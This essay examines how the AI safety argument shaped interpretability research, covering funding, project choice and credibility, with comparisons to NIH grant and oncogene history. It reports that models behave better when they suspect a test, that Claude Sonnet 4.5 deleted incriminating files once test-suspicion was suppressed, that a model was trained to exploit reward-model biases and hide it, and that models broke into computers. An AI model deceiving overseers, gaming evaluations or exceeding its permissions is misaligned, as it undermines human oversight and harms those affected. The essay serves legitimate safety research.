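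By 2025 and 2026 interpretability had more competition. ARENA had broadened its teaching, and Open Philanthropy was asking applicants to look beyond sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied way to find features. The Anthropic Fellows programme lists mechanistic interpretability as one of six research areas. These facts are consistent with interpretability attracting a smaller share of recruits even as the number of papers rose, but none of them measures that share.

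More than 40% of the first group of Anthropic Fellows later joined the company full-time, according to *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, by the grant-writing service Granted AI. The figure covers all the research areas and doesn't show which teams hired the fellows, so it would include someone hired to make the next model faster as well as someone hired to study a model's hidden goals.

Commenters on the forum post that compared interpretability to the space race argued about this question. One thought companies' main commercial reason for backing the field is that it prepares people for ordinary machine learning engineering jobs better than any other alignment research does. In this view, companies also know how to judge the work, and internships in it fit their usual hiring. The commenter was also confident that a fair number of young researchers choose the field because it keeps well-paid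 jobs open to them.

Another commenter accepted that trainees may think this way but doubted that the companies do, and pointed out that the two claims have very different implications. This commenter didn't believe that Google DeepMind supports Nanda's mentoring at MATS to find people to build more capable models, or that anyone hiring for its interpretability team thinks in those terms. The commenter allowed that recruitment might help to justify the safety team as a whole, but thought this would be a mistake by the company. The commenter also found it plausible that recruitment was an explicit reason for Anthropic to take on junior interpretability researchers.

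The first commenter replied that Nanda has unusual freedom, but that Google DeepMind would be much less happy about employees spending time mentoring if other machine learning researchers didn't respect the results. This claim is weaker and more believable. A company can tolerate a project because it looks like good engineering without having started it for that reason.

A third participant asked whether the cause might run the other way, with people who already like machine learning engineering deciding to work on safety and then picking the branch that suits them. If so, the safety argument drew them to safety, and their skills led them to interpretability. This would explain why interpretability is popular on safety courses without assuming that anyone is cynical. It also suggests that if the safety argument lost its force, many of these people would return to ordinary engineering rather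 than do interpretability for another reason.

Following trainees for several years would give better evidence. If career value is the main attraction, those who studied interpretability should move into capabilities work more often than equally skilled trainees from other branches of safety. If most of them stay in safety even when they have better-paid offers, the career explanation becomes much less plausible.

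### Which money needed the argument?

The one informed guess about company budgets comes from the commenter who defended Google DeepMind's motives. The commenter thought that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding for company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover, based on personal experience and on what these teams work on. If this is right, the safety argument, reputation and the wish to attract staff who care about the subject would together explain most of the funding. Anthropic is the company where the safety argument is most likely to have made a difference, because its founders gave safety as their reason for starting it. But Amodei also expected interpretability to bring in business, so part of the team would probably exist without the safety argument.

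Philanthropic grants for interpretability depended most directly on the safety argument. Funding from DARPA and the NSF mostly didn't depend on it, and OpenAI had an existing problem to investigate. Goodfire's investors fall in between. Menlo's stated reason for investing didn't depend on worries about catastrophe, but those worries had helped build the field that the people it backed came from.

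The safety grants of 2022 were small compared with Goodfire's two funding rounds, but they came before Goodfire existed, when no venture investor was offering $50 million for this kind of research. A dollar for interpretability was therefore much harder to replace in 2022 than in 2026. Even now, a safety funder may be the only one willing to pay for work that customers don't ask for.

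## Did the safety argument change which problems are studied?

A safety grant can change what a researcher studies, or only how they describe it in the application. It is hard to tell which has happened in interpretability, because companies don't publish the projects they turned down. Social scientists have studied the same problem in medicine, where the records are much better.

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

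The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics. It also sets aside money for topics it has chosen and invites applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change the direction of their research.

Myers needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. An algorithm compared the invitation with the scientist's earlier papers by calculating

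similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b),

where *a* and *b* are two documents and w(j, a) is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*. The weight is higher if the topic comes up often in that document and lower if it is common everywhere, so two papers that keep mentioning the same rare virus score as very similar. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying changed with similarity and with the money on offer, allowing for the number of rivals an applicant could expect. Comparing the two effects gives a price for changing direction.

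Moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funding. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year, which implies initial funding of about $330,000 a year. One standard deviation is a small shift. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The next project might be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, or a new way to track genetic changes in viruses. Each is roughly one standard deviation further from the Zika work than the one before.

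*Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's short summary of the study, reports that similarity to past work counted for much more than money when scientists decided whether to apply. But NIH staff told Myers that they use invitations to fill areas where they have no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding those areas, so moving people to a topic they like could cost less. Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them.

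Interpretability researchers probably need less money to change topics than virologists do. A single piece of equipment in a biology lab often costs more than $100,000, while someone who has been probing a language model for grammar can probe it for deception on the same computers. They still have to learn a new literature and find the new problem interesting. If those obstacles are similar to those in biology, the $300,000 to $1 million per project that Schmidt Sciences offered for work on deception would mostly attract people whose work was already close to the subject.

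The estimate also depends on comparing new proposals with earlier publications, so it doesn't cover students who haven't published. Many people in mechanistic interpretability entered the field as students, through safety training programmes. The safety argument probably influenced their choice of problem more than it influenced an established professor's.

### Genes that Congress could understand

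In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura studied a case in which both students and established researchers moved into a field in large numbers. Few molecular biologists worked on cancer until the mid-1970s. By 1987 the NIH was spending $194.4 million a year on genetic manipulation in cancer research, about twelve times as much as in 1977. Its spending on projects about oncogenes, which are normal genes that can turn into cancer genes, rose from $5.5 million in 1983 to $103.2 million in 1987. Some of the early growth may have come from relabelling, because the NIH created the oncogene category only in 1983.

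After interviewing researchers and administrators and observing laboratories, Fujimura attributes the shift to a package of theory and tools. If correct, the theory would provide one explanation for more than a hundred diseases. The tools, which cut and recombined DNA, had become easy to use. By 1982 researchers could follow recipes from a manual and order many of the materials by post. One student with no experience of DNA sequencing worked out about 1,000 letters of a gene in seven months. Together, the theory and tools gave researchers what Fujimura calls "doable" problems, which a laboratory could solve with its existing staff and money and then publish the results.

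The package also suited its funders. The National Cancer Institute had spent almost $1 billion on a cancer virus programme that critics attacked for producing little of use to patients. Oncogenes came partly out of that programme, so they helped to justify the spending. They were also easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. The institute's director, Vincent DeVita, told Fujimura, "Oncogenes they know. How do they know? I tell them." He would point at a congressman and say that they both carried genes believed to cause cancer.

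Because the budget was nearly flat, other research had to shrink. Chemotherapy research lost about 30% of its funding in six years, which DeVita attributed to scientific reasons. A graduate student studying the immune system recalled a professor advising, "There's the funding, go for it." The student applied for a grant and switched to an oncogene, reasoning that they could always change again later.

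Fujimura's evidence shows clearly how people made these decisions, but it can't separate the effect of the money from the appeal of the science. Following the crowd wasn't a mistake in this case. Two of the virologists behind the theory won a Nobel Prize in 1989, and doctors now treat several cancers with drugs that target the products of such genes.

Like DeVita's pitch, the safety argument makes an obscure kind of research easy for a funder to care about. But a good pitch only gets people to want a result. Oncogene research grew so quickly because ordinary laboratories could also do the work, and the most popular tool in interpretability seems to have spread for the same reason.

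### The autoencoder years

Sparse autoencoders were also based on a theory. The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts wherever they don't interfere. If that is right, studying individual neurons reveals little, and researchers need a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. In 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which did this for a small language model, and many similar papers followed.

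Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It hoped they could turn any activity in any model into a readable form, which would have made most other interpretability work easier. In practice, the team tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately and with fewer features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why progress on these two measures taught the team so little. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was never likely, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly smaller error would make possible.

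Other researchers raised the problem at the time. In a series of forum comments, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that a language model usually predicts text much worse when its real activity is replaced with an autoencoder's reconstruction, about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Papers tended to report the damage on a scale that made it look small. Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, agreed in reply that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

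The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget something also went poorly. The autoencoders were still useful for exploration, and helped find features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person. The team cut back its work on autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the whole field's effort on them.

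Autoencoder research looks a lot like a package of theory and tools. A newcomer could train an autoencoder on an open model, improve a score and write a paper without deciding what the score was for. The safety argument gave people a reason to want a complete list of a model's concepts, but it didn't determine which score they used, and someone who wanted the list out of scientific curiosity would probably have used the same one. It also didn't stop people from working on the wrong measure for much of a year, even on a team whose members cared a lot about safety.

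### How Google DeepMind now chooses a project

The team announced its new approach on 1 December 2025. A focused project starts with a theory of how the work could help the arrival of human-level AI go well. The researchers use this theory to pick a problem that somebody has to solve along the way, which they call a North Star. They usually can't study it directly because it concerns future models, so they look for a proxy task that they can study on a current model. Before starting, they ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress on the North Star, and if it wouldn't, they need a different task.

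One possible long-term aim is to take a model that may be secretly working against its developers and find evidence of it. The exercise in which groups searched for a model's hidden goal is an imperfect proxy for this task. The searchers had a set of training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some of the winning solutions amounted to a clever text search. The team doubts that this would work on a real case.

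Next, the researchers try every method that might work, starting with those that take the least work. They prompt the model, read its written reasoning, or write the first words of its answer ("My secret plan is") and let it continue. Probes and steering also take little work. They build something new only when the standard methods have failed. Then they look for flaws in their own result by asking how a method could succeed at the task without meeting the real goal. For example, a lie detector might score very well by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

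Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team wants them to work in a setting that resembles future systems. Toy models and GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 124 million weights, don't qualify because their quirks may not carry over. The team still allows such projects but holds them to a higher standard. After a fixed period, ideally two weeks, the researchers have to show that their findings make some real task possible, even one they chose afterwards. If they can't, they may extend the period once.

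These rules change which problems people study. The 2021 paper that made safety the leading reason for mechanistic interpretability was about toy transformers. The same project would now have trouble getting approved by the Google DeepMind team, although that team and the one behind the paper both give safety as the reason for their work.

The Google DeepMind team hoped to make AI safe when it was pursuing reverse engineering, and it still does, so the safety argument can't by itself explain why its work changed in 2025. The team says that it had seen how far it was from a full account of any model, and that models had begun to misbehave in ways worth investigating. Safety researchers had written for years about models that recognise tests and behave better during them, but according to the team nobody had observed more than minor signs of this before 2025, so someone who wanted to fix the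 problem in 2022 had no real model to work on.

Google could also have pressured the team. The team denies this, saying it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. It also says that safety researchers outside the AI companies had been recommending a similar approach. This supports the denial a little, since those researchers had no need to satisfy Google.

### Can a task score measure understanding?

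A task may reward the wrong kind of work. A method can pass the test by improving a score without explaining anything, while an explanation that takes three years to develop will have no results after two weeks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* made a similar complaint about comparing interpretability with methods that don't look inside the model. The Google DeepMind team's favourite example, the repair of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests, supports the objection. By the team's own definitions, the repair wasn't interpretability, because the researchers used the model's internals to control it, not to understand it.

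Cancer researchers had the same worry. A senior scientist told Fujimura that new professors need quick data to win their first grant, so they avoid fundamental problems and add "one little piece" to a popular problem instead. The scientist thought this made their work too superficial. Another said that funders wouldn't support anyone who told them to expect no progress for five years.

The team replies that a task can test understanding directly. Researchers can try to find a hidden goal or, more simply, use an explanation to predict what will happen when they change something inside the model, then make the change. Someone who understands the model should predict the result correctly, which someone with only a plausible story often won't do. A commenter on the post cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's remark that a scientific approach gains its status by solving a few problems its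 practitioners consider acute.

The two-week limit is also flexible. The team describes it as a time to check in, and people can continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. The team also accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of model, needs longer. Its best evidence that researchers need some limit is the year spent on autoencoders, when they had plenty of freedom and a metric that kept improving but gained less understanding than they did from a few tasks.

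The team's reply works well for research that can make predictions early, but less well for explanations that predict nothing until they are nearly complete. A team leader who enforces the limit strictly will lose some of those explanations.

### Anthropic shortens its horizon

On 3 December 2026, a year after the Google DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved from aiming for complete reverse engineering to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so by mid-2028 at the latest. In April 2025, Amodei was betting on a reliable scan for advanced models between 2030 and 2035.

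The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that doesn't show up in a model's written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. Lindsey cites the security incidents, the need to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, and the fact that recent models' written reasoning is less revealing. Lindsey thinks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

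Anthropic's interpretability team still does basic science. It studies how models reason and how their training generalises, and it has started describing that reasoning at different levels of abstraction. For example, a researcher might ask what the "assistant" character in a chatbot consists of without first tracing every component that contributes to it. The team now gives lower priority to answering such questions by compiling a complete list of a model's components.

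Safety is the stated reason for these choices, but a company unconcerned about catastrophe might have made some of them too. Anthropic's models broke into other people's computers, and the company needed to tell customers and the public why. Lindsey lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment among the things now in demand. Commercial and safety motives both favor this work, so the change of direction can't show which mattered more.

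### A start-up goes back to the neurons

While the two company teams were moving away from reverse engineering, Cammarata, a researcher at a venture-funded start-up, said it might be much easier than people thought. In the October 2026 essay that interested Altman, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks. If so, researchers can study the network directly instead of training a second one to break it into readable parts.

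Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was a mistake. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

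The essay's other evidence from image models comes from the improved InceptionV1 with the readable last layer. Cammarata trained versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions used broader concepts, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each. Superposition predicts that a small network, short of neurons, should combine unrelated concepts instead.

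According to Cammarata, most of the language-model neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs have one job that expanded over time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs. From early checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when they fire in a given direction, positive or negative. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and different tests, and Cammarata warns that the new one depends on what counts as one job and how much weak firing counts.

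A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more careful measurements on a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the part of the network studied raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model using the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong firing with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

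These results are impressive but not conclusive. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with any given neuron. A small rise in loss can also be equivalent to a large cut in training compute, as Bushnaq argued about autoencoders. If doubling a model's training compute lowered its loss by 3%, for example, a 2.9% rise would be like throwing away nearly half the compute. The paper's five authors, including Cammarata, all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability.

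The Information called the research controversial in its headline. The Google DeepMind team had published a less hopeful view ten months before the essay. The team thinks networks have some readable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules that also matter for performance. It thinks researchers have made little progress on the tail. Goodfire's results also fit this view fairly well, since they are best for neurons that fire strongly. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to explain the weak activity that Tigges and colleagues switched off.

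Some support has come from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so readable neurons don't necessarily make a model easy to edit.

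Shone did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Dunlap works at Anthropic, which owns shares in Goodfire but has also done plenty of research based on the older view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the pair then tested neurons on safety problems, which Goodfire's paper on neurons doesn't attempt in its main tests. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Most of the methods the pair tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. The safety setting plausibly affected which questions people asked about the same neurons, though two research projects are a very small sample.

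### Who protects the long term?

In 2025 and 2026, two teams that had wanted full understanding of models for the sake of safety turned to nearer goals, and some of the most ambitious new basic science came from a company that has to make money for its investors. These events don't fit very well with what defenders of safety funding often assume, which is that a funder who worries about catastrophe will pay for years of work on how models function, while commercial customers want results soon.

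Safety funders have a good reason to prefer short projects. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI becomes too dangerous for new research to help. A one-year project then has an 80% chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power). The longer project's results would have to be more than seven times as valuable for the two projects to have the same expected value. If the yearly chance is 2%, the figures are 98% and 82%, and the longer project's results need to be only about a fifth more valuable. Funders who are most convinced by Amodei's race therefore have less reason than others to fund slow research, unless they think nothing quicker will work.

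There are three reasons not to conclude too much from this. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI still aims at full understanding and gives safety as the reason. Goodfire's investors have been funding it for only a couple of years, and Cammarata's explanation of how neurons grow first appeared in a 2021 OpenAI paper, so some of the start-up's long-term research began under earlier employers. The Google DeepMind team wants reverse engineering to continue as one of many approaches, as long as it isn't the dominant one.

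If every safety team sensibly works on the nearest danger, long-term understanding will depend on start-ups, science agencies and a few stubborn researchers, even if people want long-term research done. A safety funder who thinks that would be a mistake can't rely on the safety label to prevent it. The funder would need to set aside money for slow research and judge it by standards it can meet.

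## Has the safety argument helped or hurt the field's credibility?

A field can gain money and recruits while others lose faith in its results. The safety argument has affected interpretability's credibility differently among three audiences. Other researchers judge whether an explanation of a model is correct and worth building on. AI companies decide whether a tool should affect how they train or release a model. Officials and the public can rarely check the work themselves, so they mostly rely on what researchers, companies and journalists tell them.

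### What "mechanistic" came to mean

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe four ways people use the word "mechanistic" for interpretability research. In the strictest sense, the work identifies causes inside a model, as research on induction heads does. More loosely, the word covers any study of a model's internals. It can also mean only that the researchers belong to the community that grew up around Olah's work, or it can cover all interpretability research on language models. In 2024 the language researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

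Nanda's popular 2022 guide shows how hard it had become to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other work by its methods. The guide classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. But the guide classed ROME, a paper that used the technique to edit facts in a model, as non-mechanistic, even though Nanda credited the technique to ROME. Other researchers had already applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020.

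Mechanistic researchers formed a separate community, and until mid-2023 most of their work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Safety concerns were part of the reason, since some people in the alignment community argued that publishing would help others build dangerous AI. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this work existed, and mechanistic researchers may have taken the others' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Reading lists for newcomers often started in 2021 or 2022, leaving out work on language models that went back to 2016.

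The two groups clashed in 2023, after mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, complained that a paper on representation engineering, the method Hendrycks favours, ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines (the simpler methods that a new one has to beat). Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Language researchers had also been publishing on sparse encoding since at least 2018, five years before sparse autoencoders became popular.

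Nobody has measured how much time this repetition wasted. Belinkov asked mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP conferences, and BlackboxNLP invited some of them to a panel in 2023. Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers were engaging more with academic conferences, but not with the specialised ones where people studied the same problems.

The community also made interpretability much more popular, and Saphra and Wiegreffe give it full credit for that. They describe language researchers adopting the "mechanistic" label because students and funders were asking for it. But *Unboxing the Black Box*, written a year later, says academics haven't broadly adopted the term. Either way, the safety argument got academics to notice the field before they trusted it.

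### A dead fish in a scanner

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found parts of the fish's brain that appeared to respond. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some were bound to seem to respond by chance, and the standard analysis didn't correct for this.

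*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and some harder ones. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

The obvious remedy is to apply the same method to random networks and see whether the trained one does better. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

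p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the trained one passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if no more than four of them match it.

One experiment applied this test to BERT, an early language model, with probes that tried to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from 100 versions with random weights at any layer. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn for itself that "terrible" usually belongs to a bad review. The probes' success therefore reveals very little about what BERT learned.

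Some findings pass this test. Probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity when it reads their names. Much of that information is already in the numbers the model assigns to each word before further processing. But by the final layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on versions whose processing layers had random weights, so the trained model had learned something more about geography.

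A harder problem is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and its output switches on if either is on. A researcher who removes B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour, and may claim that A is the circuit. Another who removes A could say the same of B. To show that the explanation based on B is incomplete, someone has to force A on while the input is off. The output then switches on even though B is off. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which experiments would distinguish between the competing explanations.

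A more direct check of sparse autoencoders is to build artificial data from known features and see how many the autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% were recovered. Real models may differ from artificial data, but the result is a good reason not to treat a list of readable features as a list of what a model uses.

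### Did the safety argument lower the standards?

The weak standards are older than the safety argument. By 2018 researchers had found this problem in saliency maps, and in probes that appeared to extract more information from random networks than from trained ones. Neuroscientists and psychologists made comparable mistakes without encouragement from an AI safety movement.

The safety argument may still have slowed the improvement. By 2019 language-processing researchers were criticising probes that lacked proper baselines and designing better ones. Many mechanistic researchers entered the field later and from outside it, often through safety programmes, so they had to learn some of these lessons for themselves. No mechanistic community grew up without the safety argument, so the nearest comparison is the language-processing community, which made similar mistakes with similar tools and started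 correcting them earlier.

High hopes probably added to the field's credibility problem. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks many people were excited about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a step towards listing everything inside a model and checking it for danger. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on SAEs didn't consistently beat simple baselines. They also noted how few negative results had been published. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team writes, "We really wanted SAEs to win", and admits that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong baseline.

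But these were researchers from the same community correcting themselves, and its informal publishing habits helped. Google DeepMind's team published its own disappointing results as a forum post because it didn't think they would make a good paper. The forum's editors promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results. However, this informality makes it hard for outsiders to tell a firm finding from a passing idea. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) honestly asks readers to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, but this gives little guidance to readers who have never attended one.

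### The probe that won

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published Google DeepMind's post in March 2025. They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and might favour sparse autoencoders. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with a "jailbreak", wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. They counted a harmful request as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

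The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections, with jailbreaks the detectors had never seen. Some requests only looked harmful, such as one that quoted a dangerous instruction and asked the model to repeat it in capitals. The researchers had expected a detector limited to a few meaningful features to do well on this test, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

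An ordinary probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't properly separate even the training requests. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new requests of the same kind. But it did worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a probe on activity that the autoencoder had rebuilt. On unfamiliar requests, it scored about 0.05 lower than a probe trained on the original activity, because the autoencoder had lost some of the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a harmful request above a harmless one, so the probe trained on rebuilt activity would get about one pair in 20 wrong, compared with one in 1,000 or fewer for the original.

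The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of training requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless group contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking at punctuation. The researchers fixed the data, which helped the probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler methods, so even this may not have required an autoencoder.

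Marks disputed the lesson, arguing that even a sparse autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce a better detector of harmful intent, because that depends on whether a few concepts are enough to define harmful intent. If a simple classifier works well enough, Marks said, people should lower their opinion of interpretability in general, since someone who only uses a probe to sort requests isn't explaining anything. The Google DeepMind team replied that the harmful-intent result was one of several failures, and that good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if sparse autoencoders were a big advance.

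I think the team's reply is a good reason to expect less of the tool, but I also think Marks's objection is a good reason not to conclude too much from one task.

The failures also don't show what better autoencoders could do. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) found that autoencoders trained only on medical text reconstructed the model's activity better than those trained on a broad mixture. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga still calls them the best attempt so far at separating a model's concepts, though agarriga's own research got no use from them.

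### What Claude did when it stopped suspecting a test

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit is probably the field's best-known practical success. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports more complicated results than the usual summary, which is that misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

The main test had 100 invented situations that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activity that might represent suspicion of a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Subtracting each direction in turn always made the model voice suspicion less often. But most subtractions left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

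The team also compared these results with a meaningless alternative, as the dead salmon critics recommend. Subtracting ten random features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour. This makes it much less likely that any sufficiently strong interference would have caused the misbehaviour.

The result varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, suspicion suppressed | Misbehaviour by the older Sonnet 4 |
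|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

With 100 situations, an 8% result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the interference by hand to get the largest effect without making the model incoherent. In one example, the altered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an act. The model may have stopped treating the situation as a possible test, or the interference may have made its reasoning less careful.

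The audit supports the claim that suspicion of tests explained part of the model's good behaviour, though probably not all of it. The result is believable because Anthropic published the weak effects along with the strong one, and because the findings were awkward for a company about to release the model.

### Turning activity into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary English. Its inventors include Subhash Kantamneni, the first author of the negative study of sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activity *h* into a few short passages of text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the list as *ĥ*. Training reduces

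error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt list. A good description should contain enough information to recover the activity.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's guesses about what a language model might be attending to in a passage, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines these biases by comparing tools that start from plausible guesses with tools that start from deliberately bad ones. The researchers avoid calling any guess "true" there, because nobody knows what the underlying computation is.

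Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the kind of model used in the hidden-goal exercise. The model's trainers had invented an academic paper listing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They trained Haiku to exploit many of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in its scoring.

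Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test.

This is an improvement on a hard task, but the tool still failed in at least 85% of investigations. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The actual chance is probably lower because the attempts share the same tool and target. Someone would also have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

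As in the original exercise, searching the training data also worked well when it contained the suspicious documents, and the new tool added nothing there. The tool is useful when such documents are missing or too rare to find. Anthropic also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The researchers had good reasons, and they settled the rules before scoring all the runs, but a test designed and scored by outsiders would be more convincing.

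The tool's descriptions are often wrong in their details. One included the false claim that a short poem about a rabbit contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers can check that claim against the poem, but they can't check claims about what the model believed in the same way, so they look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. The tool also produces about 500 tokens of text for each list it reads, so using it to monitor everything a model does would take too much compute.

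The most convincing example came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this, so a sceptic can accept the result without trusting the descriptions.

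### Who has become easier to convince?

Practical safety tests have made particular interpretability tools more credible, mostly because the tools could realistically have failed them. The tests have done less to support the larger claim that researchers understand how models work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even a practical benchmark can mislead unless results are compared with those from random networks or some other meaningless alternative.

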